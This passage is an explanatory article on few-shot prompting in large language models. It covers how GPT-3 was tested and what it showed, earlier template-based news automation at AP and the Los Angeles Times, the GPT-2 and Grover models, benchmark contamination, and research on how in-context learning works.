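# Few-Shot Learning in Large Language Models and Automated Writing for News and Other Media

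## What is few-shot learning, and how was news written automatically before it?

Few-shot learning is a way of getting a large language model to do a task by showing it a few worked examples. The examples go into the model's input, and the model continues that text. The model itself does not change. Machine learning researchers already used the term in a wider sense, but its present use dates from 2020, when OpenAI presented a model called GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that GPT-3 could do many tasks this way and could write short news articles that readers had trouble telling from ones written by people.

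Newsrooms had published automated stories for years before few-shot learning, mostly about company earnings and sport, using software that contained no language model. That software made few factual errors but could produce only a narrow range of stories. Language models can generally produce a wider range but make more factual errors.

### How a language model writes

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A much simpler procedure then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model for another round. A 200-word article takes about 270 rounds.

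Suppose a headline begins "Council votes to close". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume only four tokens could come next. The middle column below gives made-up probabilities for them.

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| library | 68% | 50% | 38% |
| school | 25% | 30% | 29% |
| pool | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| volcano | 1% | 5% | 12% |

Half the time the procedure draws "library". The model then computes fresh probabilities for whatever follows "Council votes to close library": say 40% for "branch" and 35% for a marker that ends the headline. The chance of getting "library branch" is therefore 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, give the general rule, in which the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken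 given all the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The outer columns show the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add to one. At a temperature of 2, this means taking square roots, which reduces the differences between probabilities, so the draw now produces a sentence in which the council closes a volcano about one time in eight. At 0.5, it means squaring, which increases the differences. As the temperature approaches zero, the procedure picks the most likely token every time.

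With a real vocabulary the volcano problem is worse, because at any given point most of the 50,000 tokens would be silly. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) point out in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* that these tokens can together have a substantial share of the probability, even though each is very unlikely. Over many draws, some of them get picked and produce odd or contradictory phrases that readers quickly notice. The usual remedy is to exclude the unlikely tokens before drawing, for example by allowing only the 40 most likely.

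The model calculates these probabilities using its weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them and GPT-3 has 175 billion. During training, a program goes through a very large amount of text, compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. A model that has had only this training, such as the 2020 version of GPT-3, is called a base model.

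### Zero, one or several examples

The prompt is the text that a person gives a model to continue. The prompt and whatever the model has written so far must fit together in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. This limit is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3. Apart from its weights, the model has no information beyond the text in this window.

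The traditional way to fit a language model to a task such as writing news headlines was fine-tuning, which is further training on data for that task. An editor would collect thousands of stories with their headlines, and a training program would adjust the model's weights until the model gave high probability to the right headline for each story. According to Brown and colleagues, fine-tuning usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. It generally gave the best scores on benchmarks, but every new task needed a new dataset, and a model fitted closely to a narrow dataset could do badly on anything outside it.

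In-context learning leaves the weights alone and puts the task in the prompt. With no examples, only an instruction, the prompt is zero-shot:

```
Write a headline for the news story.

Story: The town council voted 7-2 on Monday to close
the Mill Road library, citing the cost of repairs.
Headline:
```

A one-shot prompt adds a single finished example:

```
Write a headline for each news story.

Story: A burst water main flooded the central bus
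station on Friday, and services moved to Park Street.
Headline: Burst main floods bus station

Story: The town council voted 7-2 on Monday to close
the Mill Road library, citing the cost of repairs.
Headline:
```

And a few-shot prompt adds several:

```
Write a headline for each news story.

Story: A burst water main flooded the central bus
station on Friday, and services moved to Park Street.
Headline: Burst main floods bus station

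Story: The county fair sold 41,000 tickets this year,
its highest figure since 1998.
Headline: County fair has best sales since 1998

Story: A judge ruled on Tuesday that the owners of the
stadium must repay $2 million in rent.
Headline: Judge tells stadium owners to repay rent

Story: The town council voted 7-2 on Monday to close
the Mill Road library, citing the cost of repairs.
Headline:
```

In each case the likeliest continuation, if all goes well, is a headline about the library. The examples carry a good deal that the instruction leaves out: present tense, five to eight words, no full stop. Brown and colleagues make a similar point about people. Someone asked for "a table of world records for the 200m dash" may not know what columns to include, and for this reason they call the zero-shot setting in some cases "unfairly hard". For a base model there is the added difficulty that an instruction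 is only more text to continue, and a second instruction would be a perfectly good continuation of the first. (Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to do what a request asks, came later.)

The number of examples a prompt can hold depends on their length. Pairs as short as these take up perhaps 35 tokens each, so about fifty would fit in GPT-3's window, compared with about seven news articles of 200 words. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples.

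The word "learning" slightly overstates what happens here. Writing the headline doesn't change the model's weights, so the next prompt has to include examples again. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

### News from templates

Before 2020, a newsroom that wanted stories without a reporter used template-based automation. Programmers and editors prepared sentences with gaps in them, and software filled the gaps from structured data, meaning data in a predictable layout such as a spreadsheet or a form. For earthquakes one sentence does much of the work:

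```
A magnitude {size} earthquake struck {distance} miles
from {town} at {time}, according to {agency}.
```

The *Los Angeles Times* had such a program, Quakebot, which in 2014 published a story on a California earthquake within three minutes of the shaking stopping. The method also suits weather and match reports because, as with earthquakes, the data arrive in the same form every time and readers want much the same facts.

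The best-documented case is the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, which began to automate its stories on companies' quarterly earnings in 2014. Nieman Reports, a magazine about journalism, described the system in 2015. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research entered figures from company filings and press releases into a data feed, and Wordsmith, a program from the company Automated Insights, turned each company's figures into a story. When the delivery company FedEx announced adjusted earnings of $2.66 a share against an average forecast of $2.70, a rule compared the two numbers and selected wording for a miss. Wordsmith chose the verb in a headline at random from a short list that AP's editors had approved, with "misses" more probable than "falls short of". The numbers came straight from the feed.

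Automation increased AP's output of earnings stories about tenfold, from around 300 a quarter. According to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*, a report on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, the new figure was 3,700, and the change freed 20 per cent of staff time. Other counts are slightly lower. Nieman Reports gives about 3,500, and White gives more than 3,000 in *Automated earnings stories multiply*, an AP announcement. Automation was also faster. AP had aimed to get 130 words out within 15 to 20 minutes of a company's press release, and Wordsmith could deliver up to 500 words in as little as one minute.

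The stories were also reliable, because a person had written or approved every phrase in advance and every figure came from a known field in the data. Editors checked each story during the first quarter of operation. When they found a mistake, the developers corrected the rule behind it so that later stories would not repeat it. By the time of the Nieman Reports article, AP had traced only two published errors to the algorithm. AP also said its error rate was lower than before automation, but it declined to give figures, so the claim is hard to assess.

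Bad data could produce false stories. In July 2015 Netflix split its stock seven to one, but the data feed did not reflect the split, so Wordsmith generated a report of a 71 per cent fall in the share price when investors had in fact gained. A business reporter would have questioned that number, but nobody had written a rule to catch implausible values.

Templates were safe but narrow because someone had to foresee every story. AP's editors had to decide beforehand which comparisons mattered and set the exact ranges for calling a gap between earnings and forecast large or small. The stories could not include anything outside the data. A human reporter who covered the same FedEx results explained that lower fuel surcharges, a strong dollar and a change in pension accounting had hurt revenue. Wordsmith's version included none of these details because AP could not get them into structured form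 quickly enough. AP kept its own staff reporting on 80 companies, and editors reviewed the stories on another 220.

*Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) compared human-written basketball reports with the tables of statistics for the same games, and found that about 40 per cent of the reports' content did not correspond to anything in the tables. This is a rough measure of how much a template cannot cover. Researchers had by then tried to replace templates with neural networks, which learn their wording from finished reports. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017) found that these networks wrote fluently but were significantly worse than a simple template system at choosing what to report and stating it. This trade-off between fluency and accuracy was visible three years before GPT-3.

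### GPT-2 and Grover

Two language models from 2019 could write something that looked like a news story on any subject, without a data feed or templates. One was GPT-2, whose best-known sample starts from two human-written sentences about a scientist who discovers a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued in passable newspaper style, adding a named biologist, quotations from him, and a theory of the animals' origin, but it mistakenly gave each unicorn four horns. Radford and colleagues picked this sample as the best of ten.

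Some selection among samples was normal. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, reported that about half of the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, and fewer on technical ones. Users steered GPT-2 mainly through the opening text. For finer control, OpenAI recommended fine-tuning, for instance on Amazon reviews to write a review with a chosen star rating.

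Prompting by example existed before GPT-3. Radford and colleagues filled GPT-2's prompt with pairs of English and French sentences to get translations, and with questions and answers to get short answers. The translations into French were slightly worse than replacing each word from a dictionary, and GPT-2 answered only 4.1 per cent of the questions correctly. When they put "TL;DR:" after a news article to prompt a summary, the result barely beat three sentences picked from the article at random. In 2020, GPT-3 mostly added scale, which brought much better results from the same kind of prompt.

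The other model, Grover, came from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built it to study machine-written disinformation before anyone produced it on a large scale (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019). They objected to prompting GPT-2 with a human-written opening because it is a clumsy way to specify what an article should be about and leaves a human-written passage at the top.

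They instead trained Grover on news alone and treated each article as a set of labelled fields: web domain, date, authors, headline and body. During training, they split each article's fields at random into two groups and had the model predict the first group and then the second, sometimes leaving fields out. Grover could therefore produce any field from any of the others. Given a domain, a date and the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", it wrote the body, then made up an author, then wrote a better headline.

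Specialising in news improved Grover's predictions. Zellers and colleagues measured perplexity, which expresses a model's average uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options. The largest Grover, the same size as the full GPT-2, reached 8.7 on new articles when given all the other fields. At the two smaller sizes, where they compared the models directly, Grover's perplexity was more than 5 points lower than GPT-2's. Human raters scored Grover's news below real news, but they rated its rewritten propaganda more trustworthy than the human originals, at 2.42 against 2.19 out of 3.

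Grover could also imitate the output of template systems, some of which was in its training data. The resemblance was superficial, because Grover generated figures like any other token instead of copying them from a source, as a template does.

Grover was trained for two weeks on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 sites. Gathering the data cost $10,000, and the training cost another $25,000. GPT-2 had needed a human to write an opening sentence. GPT-3 needed neither training specifically on news nor a human-written opening sentence. Brown and colleagues put three existing news articles in the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of a fourth, and the model wrote the article. OpenAI had also paid to train GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters as Grover, but the same model could also translate and do arithmetic.

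## What did the GPT-3 paper show about learning from a few examples?

Examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's scores on most of the tests that Brown and colleagues tried, often by more in larger models. On a few tests, the largest model, given examples, matched or beat systems that other researchers had fine-tuned on thousands of cases. More often it fell short, and on some tests it did little better than guessing.

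### Eight models, one body of text

To see what size contributes, Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the last. All eight have the same size of context window and almost the same internal design as GPT-2. Each had 300 billion tokens of training, drawn from five sources:

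| Source | Share of training | Passes through the source | Size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (filtered) | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books2, a collection of online books | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Books1, another such collection | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

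Training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text, because the researchers wanted the better sources to count for more. Raw Common Crawl text varies widely in quality, so they trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into types, to distinguish it from curated collections such as Wikipedia, and mostly kept the pages that resembled the curated ones. This reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. About 93 per cent of the words in the training data are English.

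Training every model on the same amount of text makes the sizes easy to compare, but larger models need more computation for every token. The 175-billion-parameter model used about 1,400 times as much computation in training as the smallest one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of extra parameters from the effect of extra computation. The sizes are also unevenly spaced. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is roughly two or three times as large as the one before, but GPT-3 is about 13 times as large as the 13-billion model. A sudden improvement at GPT-3 could have started anywhere between those two sizes.

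The tests were mostly existing benchmarks, which are public sets of questions with known answers, plus some new tests of arithmetic and word puzzles. For each test question, the researchers usually drew new examples at random from the benchmark's training set and put them in the prompt before the question. They also had GPT-3 write news articles, which people judged.

Drawing examples at random meant that nobody picked flattering ones. But where a benchmark had a separate development set, the researchers tried several numbers of examples on it, because more was usually but not always better, and used the best number for the test. The few-shot scores therefore depend on somewhat more labelled data than the prompts contained. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, so all their comparisons with fine-tuning involve other, smaller models.

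### Scoring the answers

On a multiple-choice test, the scoring program placed each possible answer after the question and calculated the probability GPT-3 assigned to it, so GPT-3 did not write anything. In one benchmark, for example, a question is why "my body cast a shadow over the grass", and the possible answers are "the sun was rising" and "the grass was cut". GPT-3 gets the question right if it assigns the higher probability to "the sun was rising".

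Every extra token lowers the probability of a text, so a long answer tends to score lower than a short one, regardless of which is better. For most tests, the program corrected for this by comparing the probability per token.

Three benchmarks needed another correction, because some phrases are common and therefore probable after almost anything. For these, the score was

P(answer | question) ÷ P(answer | "Answer:")

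Consider a school science question about which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the correct answer, "dry palms", has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the word "Answer:" alone, while the wrong answer, "wet palms", has probabilities of 0.003 and 0.00003. "Wet palms" is more probable after the question. But "dry palms" is 200 times as probable after the question as after "Answer:" alone, and "wet palms" is only 100 times as probable, so the program counts "dry palms" as the model's choice.

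For questions without a list of options, GPT-3 had to write the answer. Here the program used beam search, which keeps the four best partial answers at each step instead of drawing one token at random. It then compared the finished answer with the correct one. Some tests required an exact match. Translation tests used BLEU, a measure of how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. Several reading tests used F1, which combines precision *p*, the fraction of the model's words that belong in the answer, with recall *r*, the fraction of the answer's words that the model gave:

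F1 = 2*pr* ÷ (*p* + *r*)

If the correct answer is "only on moonlit nights" and the model writes "moonlit nights", precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.67.

On free-form tests, a model can lose marks by answering in the wrong form. Examples show the model the right form as well as the task, so some of the improvement from examples on these tests probably comes from putting answers in the right form. This doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests, where the program supplies the wording of the answers.

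### What the examples added

The table gives the 175-billion-parameter model's percentage of correct answers on five tests. The last column gives the number of examples in the few-shot prompts.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 64 |
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 15 |
| Removing inserted symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | 100 |
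| SAT analogies | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 20 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 20 |

TriviaQA consists of general knowledge questions, such as who painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*. GPT-3 had to answer from its weights alone. It answered nearly two thirds of the questions correctly without examples, and examples raised its score by a modest seven points. Its few-shot score still beat that of the best fine-tuned system, which scored 68.0 per cent and could also search a collection of 21 million documents.

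The same kind of prompt raised GPT-3's score on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, from 14.4 to 41.5 per cent. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of the expected answers, were less like GPT-3's training text. TriviaQA also accepts answers in many forms, including "Duchamp", "marcel duchamp" and a dozen other variants for the question about the painting.

In the LAMBADA test, the model must supply the missing last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage shows that the next word must end the sentence, so a base model gives some probability to words that would continue it. For the one-shot and few-shot prompts, the researchers turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises, with a line for the missing word and an arrow pointing to the answer. Fifteen such examples raised the score by ten points, but a single example lowered it by almost four. The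 researchers suggest that the models may need several examples to recognise the pattern.

The new format nearly halved the smallest model's score, from 42.7 per cent with no examples to 22.0 per cent with the few-shot prompt. An appendix lists a score of 77.8 per cent for the full GPT-3 on LAMBADA without the blanks. That is only slightly above its zero-shot score, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the fill-in-the-blank format, which only a sufficiently large model could use.

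In the symbol test, GPT-3 received a word with a punctuation mark or space between every two letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and had to write "succession". People have probably published little text like this, so it is a good test of adapting to something new. Accuracy rose from 8.3 per cent with no examples to 45.4 per cent with one, the largest jump in the table. Part of the gain may be due to a poor instruction. The prompt asked the model to "unscramble the letters into a word", when the letters were already in the right order, and a single example shows what the task is.

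The SAT analogies come from the American college entrance exam, which included them until 2005. A student sees a pair such as "lull is to trust" and picks another with the same relationship, here "cajole is to compliance". Guessing gives 20 per cent, and the average college applicant scored 57. GPT-3 scored slightly below that with no examples and clearly above it with twenty. There were only 374 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about five points. The improvement from one example could be luck, but the improvement from twenty is probably real.

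Examples made almost no difference on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a short description of an activity. The same was true of the original Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to, and of a set of hard school science questions. Part of the reason is that these multiple-choice tests have a fairly natural layout, so the model had less to learn from the examples. There must be other reasons, because examples did help on the SAT analogies, which are also multiple-choice.

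Translation also improved a lot, but unevenly. With 64 examples, GPT-3's BLEU score from Romanian into English rose from 19.9 to 39.5, within half a point of the best specialised system. From English into Romanian, it reached only 21.0, compared with 38.5 for the best system. GPT-3's training data contained far more English than Romanian, and its token vocabulary came from GPT-2, which was trained almost entirely on English text.

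The paper also compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned models on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests. Given 32 examples per test, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. BERT-Large, a much smaller model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per test to beat it. The best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0, so an organisation that wanted the highest score on one task in 2020 still had good reason to fine-tune.

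### Larger models often gained more

A large model beats a small one on nearly every test with or without examples, so its higher scores alone don't show that it learns more from a prompt. Subtracting the zero-shot score from the few-shot score shows how much the examples help. The table below gives this difference, in percentage points, for three of the eight models. The 1.3-billion-parameter model is close to GPT-2 in size.

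| Test | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT analogies | −3.5 | +0.8 | +11.5 |
| Winogrande (harder pronoun questions) | +0.4 | +2.1 | +7.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | +5.3 | +13.2 | +15.3 |
| LAMBADA | −6.6 | +8.8 | +10.2 |
| TriviaQA | +12.4 | +15.7 | +6.9 |
| HellaSwag | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The paper's central finding is that larger models benefit more from examples. On the first four tests, examples help the largest model most, and on two of them they lower the scores of the smallest of these three models. Brown and colleagues also averaged results across 42 benchmarks and found that few-shot scores rose faster than zero-shot scores as the models grew. They warn against treating that average as a rigorous measure, since it combines tests that have little in common.

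The analogy results are the strongest evidence in the table that the larger model was better at using the prompt. Without examples, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 52.7 per cent and the 175-billion-parameter model 53.7. With twenty examples, the larger model gained more than eleven points and the smaller one less than one. Because the two models scored almost the same without examples, greater skill at analogies alone would not explain the difference.

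On TriviaQA, by contrast, the benefit of examples shrinks from 15.7 points at 13 billion parameters to 6.9 at 175 billion. Part of the decline occurs because the larger model already answers 64 per cent of the questions without examples, which leaves it less room to improve than the smaller model, which answers 42 per cent. But examples removed about 27 per cent of the smaller model's errors and only 19 per cent of the larger one's, so the benefit declines even after allowing for that difference. Brown and colleagues are therefore right to say only that the benefit "often grows" with model size.

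The benefit of few-shot prompts does not always grow gradually with model size. In LAMBADA, the few-shot prompt lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score by 6.6 points but raised the 2.7-billion model's by 11.0, slightly more than it raised GPT-3's. The fill-in-the-blank format became useful somewhere between those two sizes, and the benefit stayed about the same in larger models. In symbol removal, scores kept rising with size. With 100 examples in the prompt, the score was 4 per cent at 1.3 billion parameters, 27 per cent at 13 billion and 67 per cent at 175 billion.

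The number of examples in the prompt mattered too. Adding examples generally raised scores more for larger models. On a symbol-removal task, a small model gained little from the last forty of fifty examples, whereas GPT-3 kept improving. This makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to one lucky choice of prompt.

### Where GPT-3 failed

Despite its successes on other tasks, GPT-3 could almost never restore a word spelled backwards, such as turning "stcejbo" into "objects". Given 100 examples, it was right 0.44 per cent of the time, and no model did better. Models receive text as tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word, rather than as letters, and this makes any spelling task awkward. But GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent of anagrams in which the first two and last two letters were in place, so tokens alone do not explain the failure.

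GPT-3's arithmetic got worse as the numbers got longer. In the few-shot setting, it got every two-digit addition and 98.9 per cent of two-digit subtractions right. With three digits, it scored 80.2 per cent on addition and 94.2 per cent on subtraction. It scored about 25 per cent with four digits and only 9 or 10 per cent with five. It multiplied two-digit numbers correctly 29.2 per cent of the time. These results are notable because nobody had built GPT-3 to do arithmetic. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time and scored less than 10 per cent on everything else.

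To check whether GPT-3 had just memorised the sums, the researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. They searched for 2,000 subtractions too and found two. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which would be odd if it were recalling memorised answers. This is decent evidence that it was calculating in some way, though unreliably.

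GPT-3 had a more serious weakness in tests that require comparing two pieces of text. In WiC, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, for instance "outfitter" in a sentence about a safari and in another about buying walking boots. The official answer is no, though a human reader might well dispute it. With 32 examples, GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent, about the same as the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers tried several phrasings of the question, and none worked well.

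In the ANLI test, a model must decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. The questions were designed to fool language models. Guessing gives about 33 per cent, and GPT-3's few-shot scores on the three parts of the test were 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 per cent. The last score is nearly halfway between guessing and the best fine-tuned result of the time. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at chance on all three parts.

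Brown and colleagues offer a possible reason. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so its processing of the first sentence cannot draw on the second. Other models of the period used the words on both sides of each position, which may suit tasks that involve going back and comparing. The paper does not test this explanation. Results on reading comprehension were also mixed. GPT-3 came within three points of human performance on one set of conversational questions, but it scored 46.8 per cent on English exams for Chinese secondary schools, where the best fine-tuned system scored 90.0.

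In most of these failures, the examples made the task clear, but GPT-3 still could not do it. A prompt can direct a model towards a skill it already has, but it is a poor way to teach a skill the model largely lacks.

### Test questions in the training data

When a model is trained on a large part of the public web, its training data may include the tests later used to evaluate it, which researchers call contamination. Many benchmarks are online, some with their answers, and many others consist of passages from Wikipedia or news sites. If contamination is widespread, a high score may partly measure memory.

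Brown and colleagues tried to keep test material out of the training data. Before training, they ran a filter that looked for any run of 13 words shared by a test and the training data, and deleted the run from the training data along with some text around it. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and the researchers discovered this only after the model was finished. Training it again would have cost too much.

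The GPT-3 researchers tried to measure how much overlap between the benchmarks and the training data had affected the model's scores. For each benchmark, they marked every question that shared a run of words with the training data, usually between 8 and 13 words depending on the test. The remaining questions formed a "clean subset". If GPT-3 had benefited from memorised answers, it should do worse on the clean subset than on the benchmark as a whole.

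In a quarter of the benchmarks, the check marked more than half of the questions. Most scores hardly changed when only the unmarked questions were counted. On LAMBADA, for example, the check marked 2,209 of 5,153 passages, and the score went from 86.4 per cent on all passages to 86.0 on the unmarked ones. The TriviaQA score went from 71.2 to 71.3.

Many of the matches were harmless. The researchers flagged over 90 per cent of the questions in three reading comprehension benchmarks as suspect, but when they checked the matches by hand, they found only the source passages in the training data, without the questions and answers. GPT-3 received those passages in the prompt anyway. In the reversed-word test, the matches were mostly palindromes such as "kayak", the only words a model can reverse by copying.

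Two results did look doubtful:

- On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, GPT-3 scored 82.3 per cent overall and 79.3 on the clean subset. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. The researchers suspect that the marked questions were simply easier, but they could not prove it.
- The training data contained 132 of the 273 original Winograd schemas, in a different layout. GPT-3's score fell from 88.6 to 86.2 on the clean subset.

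Brown and colleagues put an asterisk beside both. They also left out results on four Wikipedia-based benchmarks and a test built from children's books, because almost all of the material was in the training data, leaving no usable clean subset.

The GPT-3 paper acknowledges a weakness in this check. If the clean questions happened to be easier than the marked ones, that could raise the clean score while memorisation raised the marked score, and the two effects would cancel out. The paper considers this unlikely to have happened on so many benchmarks at once, which seems reasonable. Smaller models, which memorise less, also showed much the same differences as GPT-3, which is further evidence against this possibility.

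Other problems are harder to fix. Searching for shared runs of words misses paraphrased or translated questions. Some clean subsets were also tiny. For example, QuAC, a reading benchmark, had only 38 of its 7,353 questions left. Individual scores therefore deserve some caution, especially where GPT-3 beat an earlier system by only a point or two.

Contamination casts less doubt on the finding about examples than on the scores themselves. A memorised answer would help a model with or without examples, so it would tend to raise both the zero-shot and few-shot scores without changing the difference between them. Contamination could produce the pattern only if the examples helped large models retrieve memorised answers that they could not otherwise retrieve. That could happen on some factual questions, but it is an unlikely explanation for symbol removal, where GPT-3 did slightly better on the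 clean subset, or for the SAT analogies, where the check flagged only two questions.

### What has lasted

GPT-3's scores went out of date quickly. AI Index (2021), Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reported that systems had already reached human level on SuperGLUE, a benchmark that researchers had introduced because its predecessor had become too easy. The language models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3, so its trouble with five-digit sums does not show what they can do.

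The general claim has held up much better. One model can take on many different tasks from text in a prompt, and greater scale makes it better at this. This was also what most struck researchers at the time. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarised a workshop on GPT-3 that OpenAI, Stanford and other universities held in October 2020. Participants found it remarkable that such abilities had come from just a larger model and more data. One compared the regularity of the improvement to a law of physics, and several expected, correctly in broad terms, that much larger models would learn more advanced skills from a few examples.

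Brown and colleagues thought that scaling up models trained only to predict text would probably run into limits, partly because this training treats every token as equally important, so a wrong preposition counts as much as a wrong date. They proposed adding human judgements and images to the training. Developers have since done both, so the progress after 2020 does not show what prediction and scale alone would have achieved.

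The paper's emphasis on parameters needed the most correction. Brown and colleagues had deliberately trained very large models on relatively little text, following the best advice then available. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed GPT-3 at less than half the size. DeepMind's researchers had concluded that doubling a model's size should go with doubling the amount of training text. Chinchilla was trained on twenty tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

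## How does a model pick up a task from examples, and when are examples needed?

In 2020, Brown and colleagues found that examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's scores, but they did not establish whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises it from training. They expected the answer to vary between tasks. For instance, GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, but it seemed more likely to have learned to unscramble words from the examples in the prompt.

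Later research mostly supports them. The examples in GPT-3's prompts seem to have worked largely by showing the model which task to do, but some larger and later models can also learn a rule from the examples, even one that contradicts their training. Developers have since trained models to follow instructions, so many tasks that needed examples in 2020 no longer do.

### Inferring the kind of document

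Most documents keep to one subject and one form. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model can predict the rest better if it infers from the opening that the text is a biography. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that few-shot learning comes from the same ability. When their example prompt gives the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". A normal biography doesn't jump from person to person like this, but every line goes from a name to a nationality, which is enough for the model to infer the task.

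Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern behind a document its concept. If there is a fixed list of possible concepts, the probability of any continuation is a sum over the list:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The examples have their effect through the last term. As more are added, one concept becomes far more probable than the rest, and the model's output comes to depend almost entirely on it.

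A calculation with invented numbers shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a prompt contains only a headline, and that such a headline opens a news article three times for every seven times it appears in a run of tweets. If complete news articles are added before the headline, and each is ten times as likely to appear in a file of news as in a run of tweets, then each article multiplies the odds that the text is news by ten. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

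| Example articles | Odds, news to tweets | Probability of news |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| 1 | 30 to 7 | 81% |
| 2 | 300 to 7 | 97.7% |
| 3 | 3,000 to 7 | 99.8% |

Suppose also that 40 per cent of news articles follow the headline with a dateline, such as "LEEDS, Tuesday", and that tweets never do. With no examples, the model should give a dateline a probability of 12 per cent (0.3 × 40). With three examples, the probability rises to almost 40 per cent. The model could already write datelines, and the examples only made it more likely to write one here.

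To test the theory, Xie and colleagues created an artificial dataset with five concepts, each with different probabilities for what comes next in the text. They trained small models on 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, because every token in an example, including those in the question, is evidence about the concept.

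They then changed the data to see what the effect depended on. When every training document followed the same concept, extra examples stopped helping. The same happened when the training text contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but no lasting pattern. Finally, they wrote prompts using five concepts absent from the training data, and the models could not learn those from examples.

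That last result favours recognition over new learning, but only for small models in an artificial setting. The researchers built the dataset to match their theory, so the experiment shows that few-shot learning can arise in this way, but not that it did in GPT-3. There is also some evidence that models are not limited to recognising tasks from their training. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later experiments in which models behaved much as Bayes' rule would predict but also handled types of mathematical function that were absent from their training. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy problems to practical, large-scale settings. It treats examples in the prompt and direct changes to a model's internal activity as two ways of shifting the same probabilities.

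### Wrong answers in the examples

If examples mostly identify the task, it should not matter much whether their answers are right. A prompt for sorting headlines by newspaper section might wrongly label "Burst main floods bus station" as sport. It would still show that the inputs are headlines, the outputs are section names, and each output follows its input.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice tests (only six for the two largest models) and normally put 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct answers in these examples with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models generally still did much better than with no examples.

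Other changes to the examples did more damage:

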